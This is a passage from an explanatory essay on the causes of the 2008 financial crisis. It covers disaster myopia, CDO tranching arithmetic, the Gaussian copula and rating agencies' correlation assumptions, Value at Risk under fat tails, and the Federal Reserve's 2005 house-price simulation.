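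The two papers also disagree about when investors recognized the danger: the earlier one dates this to the summer of 2007, and the later one to September 2008. Different people may have noticed it at different times. In an article republished by interest.co.nz, Gennaioli and Shleifer point out that as late as August 2008 the Federal Reserve expected only a small slowdown if house prices kept falling. But a theory that fits either date is difficult to test on one crisis.

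### Disaster myopia

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, proposed that banks systematically underestimate the chance of rare and very damaging shocks. This older explanation came out of the debt crisis of the 1980s, when Mexico, Brazil and other countries could not repay American banks. In December 1982, four months after the crisis began, loans to Brazil by nine of the largest US banks equaled 49 percent of the banks' capital, and loans to Mexico equaled another 45 percent.

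"Disaster Myopia in International Banking" (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) traces the tendency to underestimate the probability of rare shocks to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a shock seems less likely the longer ago the last one was. Managers also have limited attention, so they treat a probability as zero once it looks small enough.

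It can be reasonable to lower the estimated chance of a shock during a long calm. Under one standard rule, which treats every frequency of shocks as equally likely at the start, the chance of a shock in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* calm years. That is 8 percent after ten calm years and 1.6 percent after sixty. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge in a footnote that a rational Bayesian would behave much like the bankers they describe when shocks are very far apart. But it is a mistake to round 1.6 percent down to zero, or to assume that the past is still a good guide when banks have spent the calm years taking on more risk.

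Disaster myopia and representativeness make different predictions about a calm so long that one more quiet year hardly changes anyone's estimate of the risk. The 2015 model of representativeness predicts almost no distortion at that point, because no outcome has become more representative than another, while disaster myopia should be at its worst. The years before 2008 cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict that experts would neglect the risk of a crash when house prices were rising quickly and the last national crash was a distant memory.

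Guttentag and Herring also help to answer a criticism of the three-state model. Sethi, in *Rationality and Fragility in Financial Markets*, objected that economists had replaced one implausible assumption, that everyone makes the same accurate forecast, with another, that everyone makes the same inaccurate one. Real investors disagree, and those who have done well recently gain more money and influence in the market. Guttentag and Herring had described such a process. A bank that charges borrowers extra to build a reserve against a rare shock loses business to banks that ignore the shock, and the careless banks may survive for decades. So even if only some bankers overlook the possibility of a crash, they can end up making most of the loans. This seems more realistic than assuming that everyone has the same bias, given how many people were openly worried about house prices.

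### Rare events in print and in experience

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of how people make risky choices, appears to contradict the idea that experts disregard unlikely outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky found that people usually give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. By that logic, investors should have worried too much about a crash.

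*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed that the way people learn the odds affects their choices. The researchers gave 100 students choices between gambles for small amounts of money. In one, which resembled deciding whether to insure against a disaster, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points.

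Among students who read a description of the odds, 36 percent took the gamble. Other students had to learn the odds by clicking two buttons on a screen, each of which produced random outcomes from one of the options. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted, and 72 percent of them took the gamble.

Across the six problems in the experiment, the median student clicked only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option. An outcome with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven tries almost half the time. All twelve students who saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of their clicks predicted 75 percent of their choices, while the first half predicted only 59 percent.

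Some analysts of American house prices also relied on a small sample, because they looked back only to 1972. If a crash had a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, a 33-year record would contain no crash about half the time.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the neglect of rare events is a psychological bias. Some hold that people weigh what they have seen correctly but have seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe this view but argue that people underweight rare events by more than small samples can explain. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on descriptions and choices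 based on experience, but that some difference remained when people had seen representative samples. An analyst could therefore have overlooked a crash without much bias, by trusting a short record.

People in the mortgage market could read warnings, but they had also lived through decades of rising prices. Hertwig and Wulff write in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* that experience often outweighs warnings when people have both, and that a warning has less effect on people who have already taken the risk many times without harm. Mount Vesuvius, for example, last erupted in 1944, and nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around it despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to move.

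Experiments with students playing for pennies are weak evidence about professional investors, but a study of investment funds found a similar pattern. In *Who Neglects Risk?* (2016), Sergey Chernenko, Samuel Hanson and Adi Sunderam found that inexperienced fund managers held about twice as much in securities linked to riskier mortgages during the boom as experienced managers did. Inexperienced managers who had already been through severe or recent losses behaved more like the experienced ones. All of them could read the same warnings, so the difference suggests that personal experience mattered.

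### Surveys, forecasts and returns

In *A Crisis of Beliefs* (2018), Gennaioli and Shleifer blamed the crisis on mistaken beliefs among home buyers, investors and regulators, and tried to show this with surveys and forecasts from the time. Karl Case, Robert Shiller and Anne Thompson had asked home buyers in four counties how much they expected their property to gain in value each year over the next decade. In the five years before 2008, the average answers ranged from 8.1 percent in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, to 13.2 percent in Orange County, California. At 13.2 percent a year, a house more than triples in price in ten years. Gerardi and colleagues observe that both lenders and borrowers used optimistic price forecasts to justify riskier loans.

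These answers show that people were too optimistic about the most likely outcome, but not whether they had considered the worst one. Finding that out would require asking them how likely they thought a large fall was. Optimism can still lead people to give a crash almost no weight. According to a Cato Institute review, people in the book's model expect both too high a return and too narrow a range of outcomes.

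Suppose that three-year changes in house prices follow a bell curve with an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance of a fall of 14 percent or more, as in Lehman's meltdown scenario, is then about 3 percent. If people raise their estimate of the average to 10 percent, the chance drops to 0.8 percent. If they also lower the standard deviation to 8 points, it drops to about 0.1 percent. A bank that prepares only for outcomes with at least a 1 percent chance will now ignore the crash, even though nobody explicitly ruled it out.

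Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) looked for the same distortion in company forecasts. In *Real Credit Cycles*, they used American firms' earnings forecasts to estimate how strongly managers overreact to news, then put that estimate into a standard model of firms that borrow. The model produced realistic credit booms and busts, and it needed only moderate bad shocks to match the rise from 2007 to 2009 in the extra interest that risky companies paid. This supports the general theory with data from outside the housing market, but it does not show what holders of mortgage securities believed about a crash.

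Investment returns offer a more direct test. If investors know about a risk and charge for it, their gains in good times should cover their losses in crashes when averaged over many booms. In research that Gennaioli and colleagues cite, Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found that periods of growing debt led on average to negative returns for its holders. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong studied bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012 and found that after lending grew rapidly, the shares were more likely to crash, yet their average return was lower. These averages include booms that ended quietly, so bad luck in 2008 cannot explain them.

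The fact that crises follow credit booms is weaker evidence that people neglect unlikely outcomes. In *Foreseen Risks* (2023), João Gomes, Marco Grotteria and Jessica Wachter built a model in which crises follow booms even though banks understand the danger. These banks lend more recklessly when they have less future profit to protect.

### The scenario that analysts did write down

The main objection to the theory is that analysts had considered a crash. A 2013 Econlib post called Lehman's five scenarios the most striking table in the paper by Foote and colleagues. But Gennaioli and colleagues (2015) cite the same paper for the claim that investors "did not even contemplate" a fall as large as the one that occurred.

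The claim is defensible if taken literally, because house prices eventually fell about twice as far as in Lehman's worst-case scenario. But it is misleading as evidence that experts neglected unlikely outcomes, because that scenario was already bad enough to ruin most tranches of a typical deal.

In their 2011 paper, Gennaioli and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They accept that investors knew house prices could decline and borrowers could default, but argue that investors were surprised by how fast prices fell and how badly AAA securities, especially CDOs, suffered as a result. On this view, investors had not considered what a crash would do to the securities they thought were safest.

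Even this version is hard to prove, because people behave much the same before a disaster whether they ignored the risk or judged it to be tiny. Guttentag and Herring admit that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia even afterwards, since the true probability of the shock remains unknown. A sudden fall in prices does not settle the question either, because lenders who had always known about the risk might also withdraw their money at the first sign that others were about to.

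Gennaioli and colleagues offer two pieces of market evidence that banks had overlooked the danger instead of gambling on a government rescue. The first is that insurance against the default of a large bank was very cheap before the summer of 2007. This is weak evidence, because the insurance would also have been cheap if everyone had expected the government to rescue the banks' creditors. The second, stronger piece is that banks lent hedge funds nearly the full value of the mortgage securities that the funds put up as collateral. A bank that expected the collateral to lose value would have lent less against it, unless it was counting on a rescue for itself.

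Guttentag and Herring suggest checking whether a firm has information about how much it would lose in a particular shock. If it has none, its managers have probably given no thought to whether that shock will happen. Lehman's analysts pass this test, because they had calculated what a crash would cost a pool of subprime loans. Their tables showed that the losses would reach investment-grade securities.

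## How small errors in default estimates became large errors in CDO ratings

A CDO contained tranches from many pools of subprime loans, so its safety depended on how often those tranches would fail at the same time. An analyst could not judge that safety just by knowing what a crash would do to one pool. The rating agencies badly underestimated how often tranches would fail together, and the structure of a CDO turned modest errors about loans into very large errors about its safest tranches.

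### Two loans, then four

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the arithmetic of tranching with a pool of two loans. Each loan has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing; otherwise it pays $1. A bank sells two tranches of the pool, each promising $1. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, and the senior tranche with a probability of 0.1², or 1 percent, which is a tenth of each loan's default probability.

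If the two loans always default together, the senior tranche fails 10 percent of the time, and pooling has not reduced its risk. An error in the estimated chance of default also matters. If the loans default independently but each has a 20 percent chance of default rather than 10 percent, the senior tranche fails 4 percent of the time rather than 1 percent, so doubling the risk of the loans quadruples the risk of the tranche.

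Now suppose that someone pools the junior tranche of this pair with the junior tranche of a second pair and divides the pool into two new tranches. The result is a simple CDO. Its senior tranche fails only if both of the original junior tranches fail. If all four loans are independent, the probability of this is 0.19², or 3.6 percent. The table shows the probability under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Loan fails | Senior tranche of a pair fails | Junior tranche of a pair fails | Senior tranche of the CDO fails |
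|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% default chance, all independent | 10% | 1% | 19% | 3.6% |
| 20% default chance, all independent | 20% | 4% | 36% | 13% |
| 10%, but each loan has a twin in the other pair that defaults whenever it does | 10% | 1% | 19% | 19% |
| 10%, all four default together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the case of the twin loans, someone who rates each pair separately makes no mistake, because the two loans within a pair are independent. But the pairs are related to each other, so the CDO's senior tranche fails five times as often as it would if they were unrelated.

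When the default chance doubles, the senior tranche of a pair of loans becomes 4 times as risky, and the CDO's senior tranche becomes 3.6 times as risky. With so few loans, then, a CDO magnifies a mistake about the default chance no more than the first round of tranches does, but in larger pools it magnifies the mistake more.

### A simulation with 4,000 bonds

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, a level of risk that would put its rating just below investment grade. A bond that defaulted paid half its face value. Defaults had a correlation of 0.20 within a pool and were independent across pools.

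Each of the 40 pools had a junior tranche that absorbed the first 6 percent of losses, a mezzanine (middle) tranche that absorbed the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche that covered the remaining 88 percent. The 40 mezzanine tranches were then combined into a second pool, which was divided at the same points. In the mortgage market, the first round corresponds to a mortgage security and the second to a CDO.

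The mezzanine tranches from the first round had a 2.07 percent chance of default and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. Yet when the researchers pooled these tranches in a second round, everything above the first 6 percent of losses, or 94 percent of the new pool, earned AAA.

The economists then changed one assumption at a time and rated the tranches again. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses that agencies add to letter ratings.

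| Tranche | Original rating | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Default chance 12.5% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| First round, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| CDO, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Too low to rate | Too low to rate | B | C |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

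If the chance of default is 10 percent instead of 5, the senior tranche from the first round of securitization loses 0.01 percent of its expected payoff, but the CDO's mezzanine tranche, which had the same AAA rating, loses half.

The CDO is so fragile because it consists almost entirely of thin tranches of other pools. Payment on a first-round mezzanine tranche falls from full to nothing as losses on its pool rise from 6 to 12 percent. The BBB tranche in New Century's pool was even thinner, at 1.25 percent of the total. If average losses are slightly higher than estimated, such a tranche can therefore pay nothing instead of paying in full.

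Ratings also leave little room for error. In default statistics from the rating agency Fitch, the ten investment grades for corporate bonds cover annual default rates from only 0.02 to 0.75 percent. An agency would need very precise estimates to tell these grades apart, but subprime lending had only a short history on which to base them.

The agencies' default estimates also relied on optimistic assumptions about house prices. Standard & Poor's had underestimated losses in its own test of a crash, and Fitch's model assumed that prices would keep rising. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period. According to the firm's chief executive, quoted by Coval and colleagues, Fitch answered that its models would break down completely, and that a 2 percent annual decline might harm tranches rated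 as high as AA or AAA.

The simulation probably makes CDOs look too safe, because it treats the 40 pools as independent, while actual subprime pools all depended on the American housing market. If one national shock drove defaults in all 40 pools, their mezzanine tranches would fail together, and the CDO's senior tranche would fail nearly 2 percent of the time, almost as often as the mezzanine tranches.

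### What the Gaussian copula computes

To rate a CDO, an agency needs the probability of every possible combination of defaults among a hundred or more securities. As the two-loan example shows, each security's own probability of default is not enough to work these out. David Li, a quantitative analyst at the financial risk firm RiskMetrics Group, acknowledged that many different sets of these probabilities, called joint distributions, fit the same individual default probabilities. His paper *On Default Correlation* (2000) proposed a convenient way to choose one.

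A copula is a function that links separate probabilities into a joint one. The Gaussian copula does this with bell curves:

1. Each security gets a random score from a standard bell curve.
2. A security with a 10 percent chance of default fails if its score falls in the lowest 10 percent of the curve, below −1.28.
3. The scores of different securities have a correlation ρ, so low scores tend to occur together.

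For two securities with default chances u and v, the chance that both default is

C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns each default chance into a cutoff on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two correlated scores both fall below their cutoffs. If each security has a 10 percent chance of default, both default 1 percent of the time when ρ is 0, 2.2 percent when ρ is 0.3, 5.6 percent when ρ is 0.8, and 10 percent when ρ is 1.

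Li uses a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years to show how much default correlation can matter. With a constant default rate of 0.1 a year for each company, the contract is worth 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they always default together.

A single correlation does not capture how dependence changes with the severity of an event. Suppose ρ is 0.3 in a Gaussian copula and one security has defaulted. The chance that a similar security also defaults is 22 percent if each had a 10 percent chance to begin with, 5.6 percent if each had a 1 percent chance, and 1.5 percent if each had a 0.1 percent chance. The model therefore treats defaults of very safe securities as almost unrelated, although a disaster severe enough to make one of them default would probably make others default too.

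This property comes from the bell curve, and other copulas don't share it. Li also lists a copula that mixes complete independence with perfect dependence. A mixture chosen to give the same 22 percent in the first case gives 14 percent in the second and 13 percent in the third. An analyst could not tell the two formulas apart using data on securities that frequently default, yet their results for the safest securities differ almost ninefold.

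The formula also contains no house prices, interest rates or unemployment. It takes each security's default probability as given, and ρ has to account for every reason that securities might default together. If house prices are the main reason, the right ρ depends on what is in the pool, so an analyst can't reuse a value estimated for one kind of security on another.

### Where the agencies got their correlation

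In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) used technical documents and 87 interviews, 29 of them from before the crisis, to trace how analysts estimated the correlation between defaults. The first CDOs contained corporate debt. To model them, bankers needed the correlation between two companies' asset values, which nobody can observe directly, so they commonly used the correlation between the companies' share prices. Tranches of mortgage securities have no share prices, and hardly any had defaulted, so analysts had little data for estimating how often they would default together.

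Standard & Poor's introduced its Gaussian copula software in November 2001. It set the correlation between companies in the same industry at 0.3, partly because this gave ratings similar to those from its older rules of thumb. An employee told MacKenzie that the agency then used 0.3 for mortgage securities too, partly for consistency. Moody's derived a similar figure from its own past upgrades and downgrades, with some adjustments by judgment. Fitch seems to have used 0.55 for subprime securities, but its software worked differently, so its ratings may have been no stricter. Fitch also rated only about 15 percent of CDOs in 2006 and 2007.

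The rating agencies' assumed correlation of about 0.3 looked cautious at the time. One estimate, based on losses from 1995 to 2002, put the average correlation between pools of American mortgages at just 0.06. CDOs built from asset-backed securities also had more varied holdings in 2001, when subprime mortgage securities typically made up only 30 to 40 percent of them. By 2004 that share was commonly three-quarters or more, but the agencies were still using a correlation of about 0.3.

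Suppose that 5 percent of loans default in ordinary times and 55 percent in a housing crash, that a crash has a 10 percent chance, and that loans default independently of one another within each condition. Each loan then has a 10 percent overall chance of default, and the correlation between any two loans' defaults is 0.25. An analyst with data only from ordinary times would find no correlation and miss the danger of many loans defaulting together.

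Suppose a tranche fails if more than 20 of the 100 loans in its pool default. It almost never fails in ordinary times, when about 5 loans default, and almost always fails in a crash, when about 55 do. When one such tranche fails, a similar tranche from another pool almost always fails too, so their correlation is close to 1. Pooling the loans has averaged out the bad luck of individual borrowers and left only the risk of a crash, which pooling the tranches cannot reduce.

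### Two groups of analysts and the risk between them

At all three agencies, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. The mortgage groups did not model correlation explicitly. At Standard & Poor's, the mortgage group tested whether a tranche would survive a harsh scenario, which for a AAA rating meant default rates like those of the Great Depression. To guard against local slumps, the agencies penalized pools concentrated in one region.

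The CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as inputs and treated mortgage securities much like corporate bonds. A corporate bond can default because of one company's bad management, and holding a variety of bonds spreads this risk. But a mortgage security already contains thousands of loans from across the country. MacKenzie argues that the two-step process gave credit for the same diversification twice. One former analyst recalled that the two groups communicated very poorly, but their usual methods could have produced this result even if they had cooperated well.

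In about 2006, out of curiosity, some CDO specialists at one rating agency applied a simple Gaussian copula to the mortgages themselves to work out which mortgage securities would fail together. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between the BBB tranches. They never wrote this up, because they knew their method was crude and rating CDOs made from these tranches was not their responsibility.

A tranche that deserved AAA at a correlation of 0.3 might not deserve it at 0.8. Suppose each BBB tranche in a very large pool has a 1 percent chance of default. In the Gaussian copula, the chance that more than 40 percent of them default is about 1 in 18,000 if the correlation is 0.3, but 1 in 150 if it is 0.8. By comparison, a corporate bond rated AAA had about a 1 in 500 chance of defaulting over ten years in Fitch's statistics. One of MacKenzie's interviewees thought even a correlation of 0.5 would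 have made CDOs built from BBB mortgage tranches unprofitable to create.

The agencies' worst mistake was to apply Li's formula to the finished ratings, with a correlation borrowed from elsewhere. The unpublished check used the same kind of formula but exposed the problem because the analysts applied it to the loans. This weakens the popular account in *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (Salmon 2009), which blamed the formula for the crisis. The formula does, however, understate how often very safe securities fail together.

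For comparison, one group rated both corporate CDOs and the CDOs built from their tranches, so it merged the underlying companies' debts into a single pool and looked for companies that appeared more than once. This made the ratings less generous, and the market stayed small. The comparison supports MacKenzie's claim that the division of labor mattered, and not only the agencies' wish to earn fees. The test is imperfect because merging lists of companies is much easier than merging the records of many thousands of mortgages. MacKenzie also has less evidence on the mortgage side, because most of the rating analysts he interviewed were CDO specialists.

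Even investors who expected subprime securities to fail could miss the correlation among their defaults. In late 2006 traders at Morgan Stanley held $2 billion of credit default swaps that would pay out if BBB mortgage tranches defaulted. To cover the premiums, they sold protection on at least $16 billion of AAA CDO tranches. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranches they were betting against, so if many BBB tranches failed at once, the AAA tranches would fail too, and the bank would lose far more than it gained. Morgan Stanley lost about $9 billion on the trade, and got out of part of the AAA position at 7 percent of face value.

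### What happened to the AAA securities

The table, based on figures that MacKenzie collected, compares the three-year default rates in Standard & Poor's CDO software with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
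| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Rating agencies stress that their grades are only meant to rank securities, and the grades did put them in the right order. But a CDO model requires default probabilities, so the agencies had to assign one to each grade. These probabilities were far too low, by a factor of more than 100 for BBB securities.

The AAA mortgage securities did much better because the tranches beneath them could absorb large losses first. Suppose that a pool loses 22 percent of its value, as investors came to expect of the pools in Lehman's forecast, and that AAA investors are protected against the first 20 percent. The remaining 2 percent falls on the 80 percent of the pool they own, so they lose 2.5 percent of their money. The pool's BBB tranche is worthless. A CDO made entirely of such BBB tranches can pay nothing, even to the holders of its own AAA tranches.

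In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig tracked losses on American mortgage securities issued without government backing. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, and the subprime securities among them had lost less.

CDOs did far worse than mortgage securities. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) counted 727 publicly traded CDOs built from asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities. These CDOs were worth $641 billion when issued, and the researchers projected eventual losses of $420 billion, or about 65 percent. The most senior AAA layer typically made up more than half of such a CDO. Even if everything below that layer was wiped out first, losses of 65 percent would mean that AAA investors lost an average of at least 30 percent, more than ten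 times the loss rate on AAA mortgage securities.

Investors who bought AAA subprime mortgage securities and held them lost only 2.3 percent of their money, even though house prices fell by almost 30 percent, so not all the ratings were worthless. But that loss was much larger than a AAA rating had previously meant. Fitch's ten-year default rate for AAA corporate bonds was 0.19 percent, so if investors recovered half their money after a default, the expected loss would have been about 0.1 percent.

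Coval and colleagues point out that even an accurate rating describes only how likely a security is to default, or how much it will probably lose, and not the economic conditions in which it would do so. A corporate bond often fails because of trouble at one company. Pooling removes most risks of that kind, so the senior tranches of a large pool fail mainly when the whole economy is doing badly. Coval and colleagues compare these tranches to insurance against an economic catastrophe. A bank that kept them because they were AAA had in effect sold that insurance, and would take losses just when its other loans were failing and its lenders were nervous.

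## What bank risk models and the Federal Reserve's model left out

Banks used a separate set of models to estimate how much they could lose on everything they owned, and the Federal Reserve used models of the whole economy to estimate how falling house prices would affect jobs. Before 2008, both sets of estimates were reassuring.

Models of this kind can go wrong in three ways. The data may come only from good years. The formula may make large losses much rarer than they really are, as a bell curve does for share prices. Or the model may leave out a cause, such as lenders refusing to renew a bank's loans. A longer record can include more bad years and show that a formula is wrong, but it can't add a missing cause. A model without lenders, for example, can't produce a run. An outcome or causal link that a model can't produce with any data is called a model blind spot.

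### Value at Risk in a calm decade

Value at Risk, or VaR, is the loss a firm expects to exceed only on a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $23 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. VaR does not measure how much more, so the loss on such a day could be $24 million or $2 billion.

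In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of financial stability, Haldane (2009) traces value at risk (VaR) to the stock market crash of October 1987. By 1989 the chairman of JP Morgan wanted a report at 4:15 each afternoon on how much the bank could lose if the next day went badly. The bank later published its method, and regulators built VaR into the international rules on bank capital.

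Suppose a bank owns $1 billion of shares whose daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The loss is worse than 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred, so value at risk (VaR) is about $23 million. If a tenth of the days in the sample instead come from a turbulent period with a standard deviation of 3 percent, VaR rises to about $39 million, although the bank owns the same shares.

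Haldane found a similar effect in real data. He calculated VaR for several British banks from their share prices up to July 2007, then added the crisis months. The figure rose by almost 60 percent on average, and for some banks it more than doubled. British regulators also asked banks to prepare for a once-in-25-years downturn. In 2007, the worst fall in GDP of the previous 25 years was 1.4 percent, but a once-in-25-years fall based on records going back to 1857 was 3.8 percent.

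An analyst with 300 years of data could still have missed the danger by fitting a bell curve to them. The monthly standard deviation of British share prices was 4.1 percent both in the decade before the crisis and over three centuries, so a bell curve fitted to either period would give nearly the same VaR. But the longer record includes more extreme falls. Measured in standard deviations from the calm decade before the crisis, prices fell by 12.7 in the worst month of the South Sea Bubble in 1720 and by 6.5 in October 1987.

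### The claim of "25-standard deviation moves"

By August 2007, a flagship Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27 percent of its value that year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008), Dowd, Cotter and colleagues calculated how long a firm should expect to wait for one such day if losses follow a bell curve. Their results are in the middle column of the table. The last column assumes a curve with fatter tails but the same standard deviation (a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom).

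| Loss in standard deviations | Expected wait, bell curve | Expected wait, fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | about 300 years |

Press reports had put the expected wait for a 25-standard-deviation day at 100,000 years, which is too short by a factor of about 10¹³⁰. The correct figure is about 10¹³⁵ years, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

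Dowd and colleagues anticipated the objection that real losses have fat tails. They called it true but irrelevant, since a probability could be 10¹⁰⁰ times larger and still be negligible. The last column shows that they were wrong to dismiss it. A loss that should never happen in the life of the universe under a normal curve is a rare but ordinary disaster under a moderately fat-tailed one.

The bell curve and the fat-tailed curve are nearly the same at two standard deviations, roughly where banks measured and checked their VaR. Switching to the fat-tailed curve raises VaR at the 99 percent level by only 13 percent. So a bank could compare its VaR with its actual losses for years, find that losses exceeded VaR about as often as expected, and learn almost nothing about its risk of ruin.

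In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb argues that when a firm reports a loss its model makes practically impossible, the right conclusion is that the model was wrong. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Two of its partners blamed a 10-standard-deviation event. The chance of such an event is about 1 in 10²³ under a bell curve, but 1 in 203 under a very fat-tailed curve. Even someone who had given the fat-tailed curve only one chance in ten billion of being correct should be practically certain of it after such a loss.

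Viniar's remark alone isn't enough to tell which mistake Goldman had made. If Goldman had estimated its standard deviation from a calm period and the true figure had become eight times as large, the moves he described as 25 standard deviations were really about three. Fat tails could also explain one such day. But if each day's loss is independent of the last, neither a larger fixed standard deviation nor fat tails can easily explain several such days in a row, so something must have connected them. The usual explanation is that many funds with similar computer models held the same shares and sold them in the same week.

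### Firms that sell together

VaR limits can cause firms to sell together. Suppose the bank with $1 billion of shares must keep its VaR below $23 million. If the standard deviation of daily changes rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, VaR climbs to $35 million, and the bank has to sell a third of its shares to get back under the limit. One bank can do this without much effect on the price, but if a hundred banks with the same limit try it, they have $33 billion of shares to sell at once. Prices fall, the standard deviation rises to 2 percent, and every bank must sell a quarter of its remaining shares.

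VaR calculations usually assume that what banks do has no effect on prices. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *The emperor has no clothes* (2002) that banks' actions do affect prices, which makes statistics from quiet times a poor guide to a crisis. In quiet times firms buy and sell for many different reasons, so their trades partly cancel out, but in a crisis they all have the same reason to sell. Past crises can show how much damage this selling did, but not how much it will do once more firms have adopted the same risk limits.

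Danielsson, Keating, Shin and other academics (2001) warned the regulators drafting new capital rules, known as Basel II, that the rules would push firms toward the same investment decisions in a crisis. In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, they wrote that value-at-risk (VaR) could "induce crashes when they would not otherwise occur". A few months later, Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated a market with and without VaR limits. In the simulation, widespread use of VaR lowered prices, increased volatility, and made slumps deeper and longer.

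A simulation can show that this feedback is possible, but not how much of the damage in 2007 and 2008 it caused. Haldane gives a rough idea of how much banks missed by measuring their risks separately. When he recalculated British banks' VaR assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time, the median rose by about 40 percent. But the calculation used data from the crisis and measured only how closely the banks' share prices moved together. The prices could have moved together because the banks had made similar bad loans, rather than because they were all selling.

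### The Federal Reserve simulates a fall in house prices

In June 2005, John Williams, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, what might happen if a housing bubble burst (*Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee June 29-30, 2005 Presentation Materials*, 2005). He assumed that by the end of 2007 house prices would be 20 percent below the staff's forecast. Households would lose $3.6 trillion, or 30 percent of a year's GDP, and save more to make up for it.

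He ran three versions, each adding another problem. The unemployment figures below assume that the FOMC followed the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate based on inflation and how far output is from its normal level.

| Scenario | Peak unemployment |
|---|---|
| House prices 20 percent below forecast | about 5.4% |
| The same, with shaken consumers who can no longer borrow against rising home values | about 5.85% |
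| The same, with the extra yield on long-term bonds up by 0.75 points | about 6.1% |

Without any fall in house prices, the staff expected unemployment of about 5.25 percent. It actually reached 10 percent in October 2009.

Williams also calculated how a central bank with perfect foresight would respond. In the worst scenario, it would cut its interest rate below 1 percent by mid-2006, preventing any significant rise in unemployment. The FOMC actually raised the rate to 5.25 percent in June 2006 and did not start cutting until September 2007. The most reassuring curves in the exhibits therefore depended on a response that nobody could have expected. Williams cautioned that the FOMC had less room to cut rates than in 2000, but he judged that year's overvaluation of shares to have been twice as large a potential problem.

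The main error was in what the scenarios assumed would happen after house prices fell. In all three, the damage reaches the economy through household spending and bond yields, but no bank fails and no lender refuses to renew a loan. The assumed fall in prices was a smaller source of error. It was milder than it sounds, because it was measured against a forecast path that was still rising, but the official house-price index that the Fed's staff used eventually fell by only 18 percent. That index fell less than others because it covers mainly the safer loans.

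The exhibits don't name the model behind these results, but FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model for such exercises, had the same gap. In it, a fall in wealth reduced spending and higher interest rates reduced investment, but it had no individual banks that could run out of capital or lose their funding. Re-estimating the model with better data on how much people spend when their homes lose value would have refined its unemployment forecast by a few tenths of a point, but it still would not have simulated a panic.

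An economist can manually add an effect that a model omits, as Williams did with bond yields. He could have added a collapse in bank lending the same way, but he would have had to think of it and guess its size. In another presentation that day, Glenn Rudebusch, also of the San Francisco Fed, did list "a severe financial crisis" among the possible consequences of a burst bubble. But only the consequences that Williams simulated had numerical estimates, and those estimates were small.

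### Why banks ran mild stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a firm would lose in a specific disaster, without anyone having to estimate the disaster's probability. Stress tests should therefore have made up for the weaknesses of VaR, but most did not, because banks chose disasters they could easily survive.

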